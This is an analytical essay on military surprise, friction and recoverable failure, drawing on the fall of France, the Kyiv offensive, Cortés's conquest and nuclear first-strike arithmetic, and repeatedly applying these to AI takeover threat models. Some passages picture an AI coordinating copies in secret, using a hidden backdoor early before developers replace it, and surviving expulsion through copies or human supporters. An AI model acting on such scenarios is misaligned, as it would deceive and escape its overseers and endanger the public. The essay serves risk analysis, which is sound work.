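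On 14 May Heinz Guderian, who commanded the German armored corps at Sedan, turned two of his three divisions west toward the English Channel without waiting for his superiors to decide what should happen next. They worried about the long open flank this created and told him to stop, first on 15 May and again on 17 May. He talked them out of the first halt. He offered to resign over the second, then used permission for a "reconnaissance in force" to carry on with most of his troops. Further north Erwin Rommel drove his division so far ahead that his headquarters lost track of him. On 20 May German tanks reached the coast and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

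The French high command worked much more slowly. Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, had his headquarters in a castle outside Paris with no radio transmitter, and he relied on telephones and messengers. By the time a report reached him and an order went back down, the front had often moved. On 19 May he proposed attacking the narrow German corridor from both sides. The government replaced him the same day, and his successor, Maxime Weygand, spent several days visiting commanders and preparing a similar attack, which came too late to matter.

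According to the correction-interval formula, an army that takes a day or more to respond can't keep its picture of a battle accurate if errors in that picture double every few hours. Nobody has measured this doubling time for the battle of France, so the formula can only describe the pattern. The Germans had plenty of disorder, including disobedient generals and a nervous high command, but their officers near the front could see a problem and act on it within hours. The same disorder did more damage to the French because they took longer to correct for it.

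Disruption did work once against the Germans, though too late to save France. On 21 May a small British force with tanks attacked near Arras and alarmed German commanders far more than its size warranted. Three days later Hitler and his generals stopped the armored divisions short of the port of Dunkirk. Historians give several reasons for the halt, including worn-out tanks, marshy ground and fear of another attack on the flank. The Allies used the pause to strengthen their defenses and then evacuated about 338,000 soldiers.

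### A ten-day plan for Ukraine

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) describes the Russian plan in detail, using captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, published the report. Its four authors call it testimony rather than scholarship, because two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions and much of the data is secret. It is probably better informed about Ukrainian intentions than about what Russian commanders were thinking.

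According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russia planned to invade Ukraine over ten days and then occupy the country so that Russia could annex it by August. Missiles would destroy Ukraine's air defenses and headquarters. Special units would kill or capture the government while columns of troops drove on Kyiv from two sides. Other forces would pin down the Ukrainian army in Donbas, the eastern region where the two countries had been fighting since 2014. According to a captured timetable, one tank army would move on to destroying scattered remnants of Ukraine's forces by the tenth day. The planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 additional troops, apparently because they expected to win so quickly.

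This was a long chain of steps, and the plan had no fallback if one failed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no point at which commanders were supposed to check progress and change course if necessary, and no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a main assumption was wrong. This was bad planning on either reading of Clausewitz, because the plan had no alternatives ready for an unpredictable war and did not anticipate an enemy who would fight back.

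The invasion still surprised Ukraine. Its intelligence services had warnings from abroad that Kyiv would be the main target, but they thought the Russian force north of the city was too small to take it and was probably there to draw troops away from Donbas. Intercepted conversations seemed to confirm this, because the Russian soldiers in the north did not believe they were going to war and were not preparing for one. Ukraine therefore kept about half of its maneuver forces in the east. It ordered troops toward the northern approaches only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were still on the road when it began. Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one.

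The intercepted soldiers were as unprepared as they sounded. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and most units received their orders within the last 24 hours. They set out short of ammunition, fuel, food and working communications, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. They drove in road columns rather than combat formations, and units got mixed up at junctions. Some soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons and asked residents where they were. The residents reported them, and Ukrainian artillery opened fire.

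The secrecy that produced the surprise therefore also damaged the attack. In the invented twenty-step attack, a 5% risk of detection at every step, with no retries, gave a 13% chance of success. If secrecy hides the first fifteen steps and has no drawbacks, that chance rises to 28%. But if secrecy also leaves the attacker's own people unprepared for the last five steps, each of those steps will succeed less often than the usual 95%. Secrecy still helps the attacker as long as each of them has more than about an 81% chance of success. Below that, the attacker would do better to brief its people and accept the risk of discovery.

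An AI attacker might avoid much of this trade-off between secrecy and preparation. A general has to tell thousands of people about a plan before they can prepare for it, and any of them may leak it. Copies of one AI system could share a plan without telling any human, though they would still have to prepare any people, machines or suppliers they depended on.

### The fight for Hostomel airfield

The most important step in Russia's plan to take Kyiv was capturing Hostomel airport, a cargo airfield about 20 kilometers northwest of the city center. *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) reconstructs the battle from fieldwork in Ukraine and published accounts. Two to three hundred airborne soldiers were to land by helicopter and seize the airfield. About 1,000 more would follow in 18 transport aircraft, and armored columns from Belarus would join them by road. Together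 they would enter the capital before the government could organize its defense.

*On the Front Lines of Kyiv* (Areh, 2026), which is based on 37 respondents and had no access to Russian sources, shows how badly Ukraine had prepared. In January, the director of the CIA flew to Kyiv and told President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russia planned to seize this airport. Most of the brigade based there had already left for the east, and despite the warning Ukraine kept guarding the airport with about 200 soldiers, mostly conscripts and support troops. According to Ukrainian investigators, the airport's managers had refused to let the National Guard in to prepare defensive positions.

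On the morning of 24 February, the opening cruise missiles missed the barracks. The defenders drove trucks onto the runway to stop aircraft from landing. At around eleven o'clock, about thirty-four helicopters arrived, and the conscripts started shooting at them with portable missiles and an old anti-aircraft gun. One advanced attack helicopter crashed on the runway and became another obstacle. But the defenders had brought too little ammunition to their positions and had to leave when it ran out. Collins and colleagues describe an orderly withdrawal, while Areh describes a collapse in which soldiers buried their weapons in people's gardens and borrowed civilian clothes. By about one o'clock, the Russians held the airfield.

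The transport aircraft never landed. Collins and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suggest Ukrainian artillery fire on the runway, the airborne troops' weak control of the airfield, or fear of losing large aircraft to the remaining air defenses. Areh reports a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that the aircraft turned back because of damage to the runway and the danger of Ukrainian fire. Areh also writes that Ukrainian artillery was trying to wreck the runway from about five in the afternoon, while Collins and colleagues place the deliberate cratering later that night.

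Ukrainian troops counterattacked toward sunset and drove many of the Russians into nearby woods. The Ukrainians then withdrew because they could not hold open ground against the armored columns coming from Belarus. Those columns reached the airport on 25 February and took it, but its runway was in ruins.

The fight for the airfield fits the argument from disruption better than any other episode in the two invasions. The defenders lost the airfield twice and still ruined the plan, because they only had to keep it out of use for about a day. Any of several mishaps would have been enough, such as a wrecked helicopter on the runway or a transport pilot who thought the landing too dangerous. The Russians needed to land, secure the whole field, keep the runway intact and bring in the aircraft, all before Ukrainian reinforcements arrived.

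The assault also came close to succeeding. Collins and colleagues do not think it was bound to fail, and they suggest that if Russian troops had entered the capital in the first hours, the rest of the invasion might have gone very differently. An opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent was headlined *Russia's failure to take Kyiv was pure luck* (2024). The Ukrainians were disorganized too, and the confusion on both sides that day could have left the runway open. Ukrainian units at Hostomel used different kinds of radio, and Areh interviewed a National Guard soldier whose unit had fired toward parts of the airport for more than an hour before learning that Ukrainian special forces had already retaken them.

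### Which Russian forces recovered

Ukraine used the time it had gained to improvise. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that it formed new battalions, some from reservists and others from military cadets and their teachers. It sent special forces to the northern front, where two artillery brigades did much of the damage. Engineers used the dams and sluices on the Irpin, a small river west of Kyiv, to raise the water by 50 to 70 centimeters, making the river a serious barrier. Ukrainian units that the Russian columns had bypassed often had no instructions from higher command, but they could see what had to be done, and many of their officers had spent years planning for a war with Russia.

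Russian commanders knew by the third day that the plan had gone badly wrong, but they needed most of a month to do much about it. They did not know where many of their units were or what state they were in. Units had not had time to exchange encryption keys for their radios, so soldiers used telephones taken from local people, and the Ukrainians listened in. In March, only 10 to 20% of the radio traffic between Russian brigades and their battalion groups was about controlling the fighting, and most of the rest was about where everyone was. Commanders kept sending new troops along the same exposed roads. By the time the general commanding the force northwest of Kyiv had a clear picture, he could only try to break through or leave. He tried to break through, lost heavily and withdrew.

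Other parts of the Russian force did much better, which helps separate the effects of the plan from those of slow correction. The air force had followed the same faulty plan, but it flew from bases in Russia, away from the confusion on the roads. It began changing its tactics on the third day, and by the tenth it had made Ukrainian air operations much harder. At Mariupol, a port in the southeast, Russian troops expected a hard fight and knew their job was to take the city. After early losses they reorganized into assault groups and captured it. In the south, Russian forces took the cities of Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting, much as the planners had intended. A rigid plan can succeed where nobody disrupts it, but around Kyiv the Ukrainians did disrupt it, and the Russians could not adjust in time.

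Ukraine also tried to slow Russia's corrections to its targeting. It had moved many of its aircraft and air-defense systems in the last hours before the invasion, and in the first two days Russia struck about 75% of the fixed air-defense sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones. When Russian planners learned a target's new position, they often left the old one on their lists, so their missiles kept hitting empty ground. Later the Ukrainians photographed damaged aircraft hangars, printed the pictures on large sheets, and hid aircraft under them. Russian analysts who checked the site would conclude that it was destroyed and, like an attacker fooled by a decoy server, see no reason to strike it again.

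The invasion's failure may show only that Russia fought badly, and analysts disagree about how much its mistakes mattered. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes the failure mainly to poor planning, logistical problems and low readiness, with Ukrainian resistance and Western aid as further causes. Collins and colleagues give the Ukrainians more of the credit, arguing that Russian supplies ran short on the road from Belarus because Ukrainian forces blew up bridges, flooded rivers and ambushed convoys. This disagreement affects how well the case applies to an AI attacker. An AI that planned and briefed its forces well would avoid the mistakes CSIS lists, but it would still have to cross the flooded rivers. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think competent troops could have made the Russian plan work, which suggests that the attacker's faults partly protected the defenders.

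Russia could also recover from its failure at Kyiv. Disruption had saved the capital, but Russia moved its effort to Donbas, and by June it was firing ten times as much artillery as Ukraine, which had nearly run out of ammunition. But Russia could not repeat the surprise, and by then Ukraine had mobilized and begun to receive large supplies from abroad.

The two invasions fit Watts's view that friction hurts whichever side has more of it and deals with it more slowly. That side was the defender in 1940 and the attacker around Kyiv in 2022. But these cases were chosen for their opposite results, so they don't show how often each result occurs. The defenders also differed in ways unrelated to speed. Ukraine had been fighting Russia for eight years and had a very large country to fall back into. France had sent its main reserve toward the Netherlands and had few troops left to block the German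 breakthrough.

### Counting surprises

A larger sample would help show how much surprise is worth. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) was an early attempt to study deception and surprise systematically rather than through a few famous stories. Its analytical lists cover battles from 1914 to 1968.

Lists of this kind have a selection problem, because tricks that decided battles get into memoirs and histories but failed ones often don't. A trick the enemy never noticed may leave no record, and a surprise attack that collapses in its first hour can later look like an ordinary defeat. Suppose, hypothetically, that armies attempt 100 surprise attacks and 30 succeed. If historians record 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, they will list 27 successes and 14 failures. Readers of that list would conclude that surprise works about two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

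A later study, *Military Deception in Focus*, used a random sample of 40 historical battles to avoid part of this problem. It found attempted deception in 30 to 53% of military operations, while earlier estimates were above 80%. The range is wide because the sample was small, and the study did not measure how often surprise led to victory.

To find the effect of surprise, a researcher would need a random sample of attacks, including failures, and would have to compare surprise attacks with others of similar strength. Even that comparison would be flawed because commanders choose when to attempt surprise. Weak armies may rely on it more than strong ones because they have no other hope of winning, and if so, a simple count will make surprise look less useful than it is. The data therefore can't show whether Germany's result or Russia's is the usual one.

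### When to use a surprise that works only once

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asked when an attacker should use a means of surprise and when to save it. His examples include a double agent, a broken enemy code and a new weapon. Using one may reveal it, so an attacker who uses it in a minor quarrel may not have it for a major one. But waiting is also risky, because the enemy may catch the agent or change the code.

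The simplest version of the problem takes only a few lines of mathematics. Suppose that an occasion to use the surprise comes up once a month, that s is what the attacker would gain by using it on that occasion, and that the surprise works only once. If the attacker waits, the surprise is still good next month with probability r. Let V be the average gain from holding the surprise and using it as well as possible. On each occasion the attacker can take s now or wait, and waiting is worth rV on average, so

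V = average of max(s, rV).

The best rule is to use the surprise whenever s is greater than rV. Suppose a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes each month. If the surprise has a 90% chance of lasting another month, V is about 4.6 and rV is about 4.1, so the attacker should wait for a five or a six. Using the surprise at the first opportunity would gain only 3.5 on average. The attacker should wait for a six if the chance of lasting is 99%, but use the surprise on anything better than a one if it is only 50%.

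Some means of surprise can be used more than once. Axelrod's later talk, *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, applies the idea to computer weapons, where the best moment to attack depends on persistence and stealth. Persistence, r in the formula, is how long a weapon stays usable if nobody uses it. Stealth, S, is the chance that it stays usable after an attack. For example, one piece of malware damaged centrifuges while showing the control room a steady, correct speed so that the operators would not notice. The attacker should act when s is greater than (r − S)V. Stealth makes an attacker less patient because the weapon may still work after it is used. In the dice example with r at 90%, a stealth of 50% lowers the best threshold from a five to a four.

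An attacker following this threshold rule will behave predictably through many small crises and then do something unexpected in a large one, so a defender who has seen no surprises in small crises has learned very little about what the attacker will do in a large one. The same rule gives an attacker a reason to hurry if it expects to lose its advantage soon. For example, an AI with a hidden way into important computer systems might act early, on modest stakes, if it expected its developers to find the flaw or replace the AI within months.

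Axelrod also suggests that surprise and deception may become easier as observation improves. The months before the invasion of Ukraine show how this can happen. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops on the border. Ukraine's foreign partners saw that the supporting units an invasion would need were missing, and correctly concluded that no invasion was coming. Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe that the Kremlin learned from this which signs its opponents were watching for, and saw that it could bring up the missing units faster than those opponents could respond. The following winter, Ukraine could listen to the conversations of individual Russian soldiers. These conversations were genuine, and they helped persuade Ukraine that the soldiers were not about to attack.

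## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés, a Spanish settler from Cuba, landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers and no detailed plan like Russia's for Kyiv. He knew little about the country, and the governor of Cuba wanted to arrest him. Fourteen months later the people of Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, drove him out and killed or captured probably more than half of his Spanish soldiers. Yet in August 1521 he took the city with the help of a much larger Indigenous army.

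Luck and planning are hard to separate in this story because the winner wrote much of it. According to *Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article in the *American Historical Review*, Cortés's letters are the only documents we can be sure an eyewitness wrote at the time. The earliest surviving accounts in Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico, date from the 1540s or later. Cortés was writing to a king whose approval he badly needed, so he had good reason to present accidents as planned.

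### From the coast to the capital

The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, authorized Cortés to explore and trade, then tried to recall him, but Cortés sailed anyway. On the coast his men founded a town, Veracruz, whose new council declared that he answered directly to the king. He then disabled his ships so that Velázquez's supporters could not go home. These moves were deliberate, but they addressed his dispute with Velázquez rather than the problem of conquering an empire with 500 men.

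Early luck helped Cortés greatly. A defeated Maya town gave him twenty enslaved women, one of whom, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl. He soon made her an interpreter alongside a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. Through them he found out that the Totonacs, who lived near the coast, resented paying tribute to the Aztecs.

The Totonacs advised Cortés to seek allies in Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had fought for decades. He hoped to arrive as a friend, but the Tlaxcalans attacked him repeatedly, and his men were hurt and short of supplies when the fighting stopped. The Tlaxcalan rulers then decided that he was more useful as an ally. Cañizares-Esguerra's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* reviews a 2018 book of the same name by the historian Matthew Restall, who gives Cortés very little credit for these events. In Restall's account, envoys of the Aztec emperor, Montezuma,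 had encouraged the Spaniards to come through enemy territory, where fighting would wear them down. The Tlaxcalans chose the rest of the route, including a detour to Cholula, a city that had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Aztecs. There the expedition massacred many of the city's lords. Cortés claimed to have uncovered a plot, but Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre as revenge.

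Montezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Cortés wrote that he soon took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. Restall thinks Montezuma was never a prisoner. In his view, Montezuma kept the roughly 250 battered Spaniards near his zoo and gardens as curiosities that added to his prestige. Either way, the Spaniards were living on an island in a lake, and the Aztecs could trap them by removing the bridges from its causeways.

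In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés had not planned for this, but he reacted quickly. He left some of his men in the capital, marched to the coast, bribed some of Narváez's soldiers and attacked at night. He captured Narváez, and most of the defeated men joined him, becoming his largest reinforcement.

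While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado ordered a massacre of unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned with his enlarged army, and the Aztecs surrounded it. Montezuma died during the fighting. Restall says the Spaniards murdered him, though they blamed stones thrown by his own people. On the night of 30 June, which they later called the Noche Triste ("sad night"), the Spaniards tried to slip away with a portable bridge, but it jammed at the first gap in the causeway. Estimates of Spanish losses run from several hundred to about 1,200 dead or captured, along with thousands of Tlaxcalans.

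### The return to Tenochtitlan

A large Aztec force caught the survivors a week later at Otumba, but by Spanish accounts it broke up after horsemen killed its commander. When the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala, Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans peace. One Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. Cortés had worked to keep their friendship, but he did not control their decision. If they had accepted the offer, he would probably have had nowhere to rest and rebuild.

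Over the next few months, several ships arrived at the coast. Some brought supplies for Narváez, because people in Cuba had not heard of his defeat, and others came from a failed settlement further north. Cortés took over their soldiers, horses and gunpowder. The ships arrived by luck, but he could benefit from them because he still held a port.

Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* traces the outbreak to an enslaved African who came with Narváez, and reports that the disease took five months to spread from the coast to Tenochtitlan. It killed Cuitláhuac, who had succeeded Montezuma and led the fight to expel the Spaniards, and Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued for the Spanish alliance. Few Spaniards died, since most had caught the disease in childhood. When allied rulers died, Cortés helped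 choose their successors, so he gained political influence from an epidemic he had not planned and did not understand.

The siege was the most carefully planned part of the war. The causeways had trapped Cortés once, so he ordered a shipbuilder to make thirteen small warships, using fittings from the ships he had disabled in 1519. Thousands of porters carried them in pieces from Tlaxcala to the lake. A feud in the ruling family of Texcoco, the empire's second city, gave him allies and a base on the shore. From late May 1521 his ships kept food out of Tenochtitlan, while his soldiers cut off its fresh water.

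The Aztecs adapted quickly. They planted stakes in the lake to stop the ships and tied captured swords to long poles to use against horses. On 30 June they lured the attackers into a trap, captured at least forty Spaniards and sacrificed them. Many of Cortés's allies went home, but most returned within weeks, and the city fell on 13 August. Unlike the French in 1940 and the Russians near Kyiv, the Aztecs do not seem to have been slow to correct their mistakes, so some other difference must explain much of their defeat.

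### A small force with modest advantages

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) drew a lesson about AI from this war and two other campaigns of the same period. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European troops. Kokotajlo was responding to people who thought an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

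He inferred that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents and is divided by infighting. It needs technology and cunning only slightly better than its opponents'. He attributed the conquerors' cunning mainly to experience, because the Spaniards and Portuguese had dealt with many unfamiliar peoples and their opponents had not. He imagined Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did.

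By analogy, an AI might not need any new physical technology. Kokotajlo suggested that better software for piloting drones, hacking, analyzing intelligence and persuading people might be enough. He also suggested that the conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might be the real rulers by the end.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. An army needs to double only seven or eight times to grow from 500 to 80,000, the low end of his range for Cortés's Indigenous allies at the siege. In the discussion afterward, one commenter compared this with an epidemic, suggesting that once the conqueror's advantage passes a threshold, the extent of the conquest may depend more on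 the number of people to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

This account fits Mexico better than a master plan. It also weakens the argument that an attacker's success depends on a long plan working, because an attacker that grows this way only has to find a useful next step and survive if that step fails. But whether Cortés's advantages were modest, and whether they caused his success, are separate questions.

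### Disease, allies and technology

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that disease was the main cause. He cited estimates that diseases from Europe, Africa and Asia killed 90 to 95% of the people of the Americas, and said that a civilization hardly exists after such a loss. On this view, the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics far more than the conquerors' cunning. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even after a 90% loss, his claim would still describe a force conquering a region 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. He added the qualification "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the post, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests.

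The 90% figure is misleading for a war that ended in 1521. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto et al., 2002) puts deaths at 5 to 8 million in the first smallpox epidemic and another 7 to 17 million in the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. If the population before the conquest was 25 million, which is uncertain, the first epidemic killed between a fifth and a third of it. Smallpox reached the capital only after Cortés had entered the city and been driven out, so it cannot explain how he survived the Noche Triste, though it probably helped him win the siege. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox the "pivotal factor" in the Aztec defeat, which may be true of the war's final year.

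Barnett had a better argument about command. An epidemic kills leaders, leaves survivors too ill to fight or farm, and may turn people against one another if nobody understands the cause. Kokotajlo pointed out that the epidemic also hit Cortés's allies. But the Spaniards at the center of the alliance were mostly immune and kept their leaders, so it damaged their ability to organize less. The disorder favored the attacker in this case because of an immunity that nobody had planned.

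Historians have also challenged the idea that this was a victory by a small force. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) surveys recent books that treat Indigenous peoples as conquerors with their own aims. One, by Stefan Rinke, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. Restall has come to regret using the term "native allies," since local leaders often made the alliances themselves. In *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero* (2016), he observes that writers have traditionally credited Cortés with the political divisions in Mexico. According to a HistoryNet review, Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" with incredible luck who survived a civil war.

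Kokotajlo can accept much of this, since recruiting other people's armies is part of his explanation. In the discussion of his talk, he said that about 98% of Cortés's army was Indigenous. The disagreement is over who was using whom. The Tlaxcalans got rid of an old enemy and won privileges under Spanish rule, which suggests that they chose sensibly. But the Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies and ended up in charge, though it took decades to gain full control. If Restall is right, an attacker can get very far without much cunning when a defender's neighbors and subjects already want to fight it.

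The Spaniards' technology may also have given them more than a modest advantage. *Burying the White Gods* argues that technology was central, including ships, navigation tools and printing presses as well as steel, horses and guns. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post quoted a military historian who thought that any one of the horses, the steel and the disciplined formations would probably have been enough. Kokotajlo answered a similar point by noting that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, and that their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. But the Spaniards could have come that close to defeat even with a large advantage. If their advantage was large, the conquest is weak evidence about what a slightly superior AI could do.

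### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases to fit the argument. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He had predicted that he would find a third case from the same period, then looked for one and found Afonso. When a listener asked about would-be conquerors who failed, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved or otherwise failed, without finding another great empire to attack.

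Narváez led one of those expeditions. In 1528 he landed in Florida with several hundred men, sent his ships along the coast to find a harbor and marched inland. The ships and the army never found each other. Hungry and under attack, the men built boats and tried to reach Mexico, and Narváez disappeared at sea. Only four members of the inland party survived. Narváez had the same kind of weapons and armor as Cortés, but he had no rich empire to seize and no powerful local ally to feed his army.

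Even the successful conquerors failed elsewhere. Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that Cortés's later expeditions to Honduras and California revealed his incompetence. Alvarado, Cortés's deputy in Tenochtitlan, tried to take the northern Inca Empire in 1534. As Dyck recounts, he made a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and found that a rival had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. Pizarro turned back from two voyages before the one that succeeded. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade open, although according to the post he completed his plan that year.

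These failures do not disprove Kokotajlo's main claim, because a single success is enough to show that such conquests are possible, but they bear on how likely one is. If each expedition against a great empire had a one-in-three chance of success, two out of two would still succeed one time in nine. The two conquests were also not independent, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Narváez's failure in Florida does not belong in the count because he had no empire to attack, but this narrows the conclusion. A small force did best where it could capture a ruler or a capital that many people already obeyed. In Yucatán, where the Maya had no single ruler, the Spaniards needed about twenty years of campaigns to establish control over much of the peninsula.

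### Surviving the Noche Triste

The Noche Triste was a recoverable failure, meaning one after which the attacker can try again. Cortés lost his artillery, most of his horses and probably most of his soldiers, but he could retreat to Tlaxcala, whose people had their own reasons to continue the war. He could also receive reinforcements through his port, and he used what he had learned about the causeways to plan the siege.

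The Aztecs tried to make Cortés's defeat final. They attacked his retreating column and then tried to win over Tlaxcala, and either effort might have worked. But they had failed to conquer Tlaxcala in decades of fighting, and they had no ships that could reach Cuba or Spain. They could therefore destroy an expedition but not the bases that supported it, whereas the Spaniards could destroy the Aztec capital. The earlier arithmetic of repeated attempts applies here, although the second attempt had a better chance than the first because the attackers had learned and smallpox had weakened the city.

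This also explains why unpredictable events helped Cortés overall, even though many of them hurt him. He could exploit a stray ship or an enemy's family feud only if he was still there when it happened, and his refuge gave him time to wait. That advantage came from geography and local politics, and an attacker without such a refuge would not have it. An AI expelled from one company's computers would be in Cortés's position only if it had copies or human supporters that the defenders could not reach.

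Spain could probably have recovered even from the complete destruction of Cortés's army in 1520. Narváez had followed him to Mexico within about a year, and other Spaniards in the Caribbean had ships, weapons and the same hope of getting rich. The Aztecs would have gained some time to recover from smallpox and prepare for the next expedition, but they could not have stopped it from sailing.

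## A nuclear first strike

The Aztecs could destroy a Spanish expedition but not the ports that sent it, and a country planning a nuclear first strike faces an extreme form of the same problem. It has to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces within minutes, before the enemy can use them. If it misses too many weapons, it may not survive to try again. An attacker's need for everything to go right should therefore protect defenders most against a first strike, if it protects them at all.

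Nobody has attempted such a strike on a nuclear-armed country, so the evidence comes from calculations, peacetime weapons tests and the behavior of governments that thought a strike was possible.

### Second-strike forces

Second-strike forces are the weapons a country could still use after an enemy's nuclear attack. The United States divides its nuclear weapons among missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies only on submarines.

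In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could defeat these forces. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to do it. An attacker could destroy every enemy weapon, which strategists call a "splendid first strike." It could cut the links between the enemy's leaders and their forces. Or it could build missile defenses that stop whatever survives.

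A few surviving weapons can be enough to defeat a first strike because hardly anything the attacker could gain is worth several of its own cities. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that finds every submarine but one has probably failed. Cutting the links between leaders and their forces may not be enough either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if the national leadership was gone.

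Strategists disagree about how many nuclear weapons could survive a first strike before it stopped being worthwhile. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long preferred "damage limitation," whose supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They think a strike can be worth preparing even if it could never destroy every weapon.

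### One hundred targets

Suppose the defender's forces consist of n targets, and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, n(1 − p) targets survive. The chance that none survives is pⁿ, the same formula as for the twenty-step attack.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
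|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | almost zero |
| 97% | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

An attacker with a 97% chance of destroying each of 100 targets has a very effective force, but if the outcomes are independent, it will fail to destroy them all about 19 times out of 20. Even with a 99% chance per target, it will fail more often than not.

Missile defense can greatly improve the attacker's odds, but only if each surviving target can launch few warheads. If each survivor launches one warhead and the attacker's interceptors stop 90% of warheads, an attacker with a 97% chance of destroying each target escapes unharmed about 74% of the time. If one survivor is a submarine with 200 warheads, about 20 get past the same interceptors.

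### Errors that many targets share

An attacker can deal with independent misses, such as those caused by faulty fuses, by sending more weapons. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99% chance and three have a 99.9% chance.

Extra warheads can't make up for a mistake that affects many targets at once. Suppose the attacker believes that all the enemy's submarines patrol one sea, but two of them have learned to slip out unnoticed. If there is a 20% chance that the belief is wrong, no number of warheads dropped on that sea can raise the chance of complete success above 80%, and the two surviving submarines could carry up to 400 warheads between them. A guidance error can also affect many warheads at once. The United States tests its land-based missiles over the Pacific and has never fired one across the Arctic toward Russia, so an unnoticed error in its data for that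 route could push many warheads off target in the same direction.

As in the twenty-step attack, shared errors make complete success more likely for a given average number of surviving targets. In the extreme case, the attacker destroys all 100 targets 97% of the time and none of them 3% of the time. Three targets still survive on average, but the chance of complete success rises from 5% to 97%. An attacker who knew these odds might well be tempted to strike. However, it would have to estimate the chance of a mistake it hasn't noticed. It can learn how often single missiles fail by firing them one at a time, but it can't rehearse an attack on every silo, truck and submarine together.

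Winter-Levy makes the same point about malware designed to disable a command network. The attacker can't safely test it on the real network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack and because discovery would waste a surprise that may work only once. The attacker has to practice on a copy, which reproduces any mistakes in the attacker's understanding of the real network.

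Defenders also have weaknesses that affect many weapons at once. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) warns that American retaliation "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system." Missiles that survive a first strike are useless if nobody can order their launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch, so assassinating the president could delay a response. Giving more people launch authority would remove that weakness but make an unauthorized launch more likely.

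### Deterrence by uncertainty

For decades, China relied on its enemies' doubt that a first strike would destroy all its nuclear weapons. Wu calls this "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) estimated how well China's forces would have survived a Soviet attack in 1984 and an American one in 2000 or 2010. In every case, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

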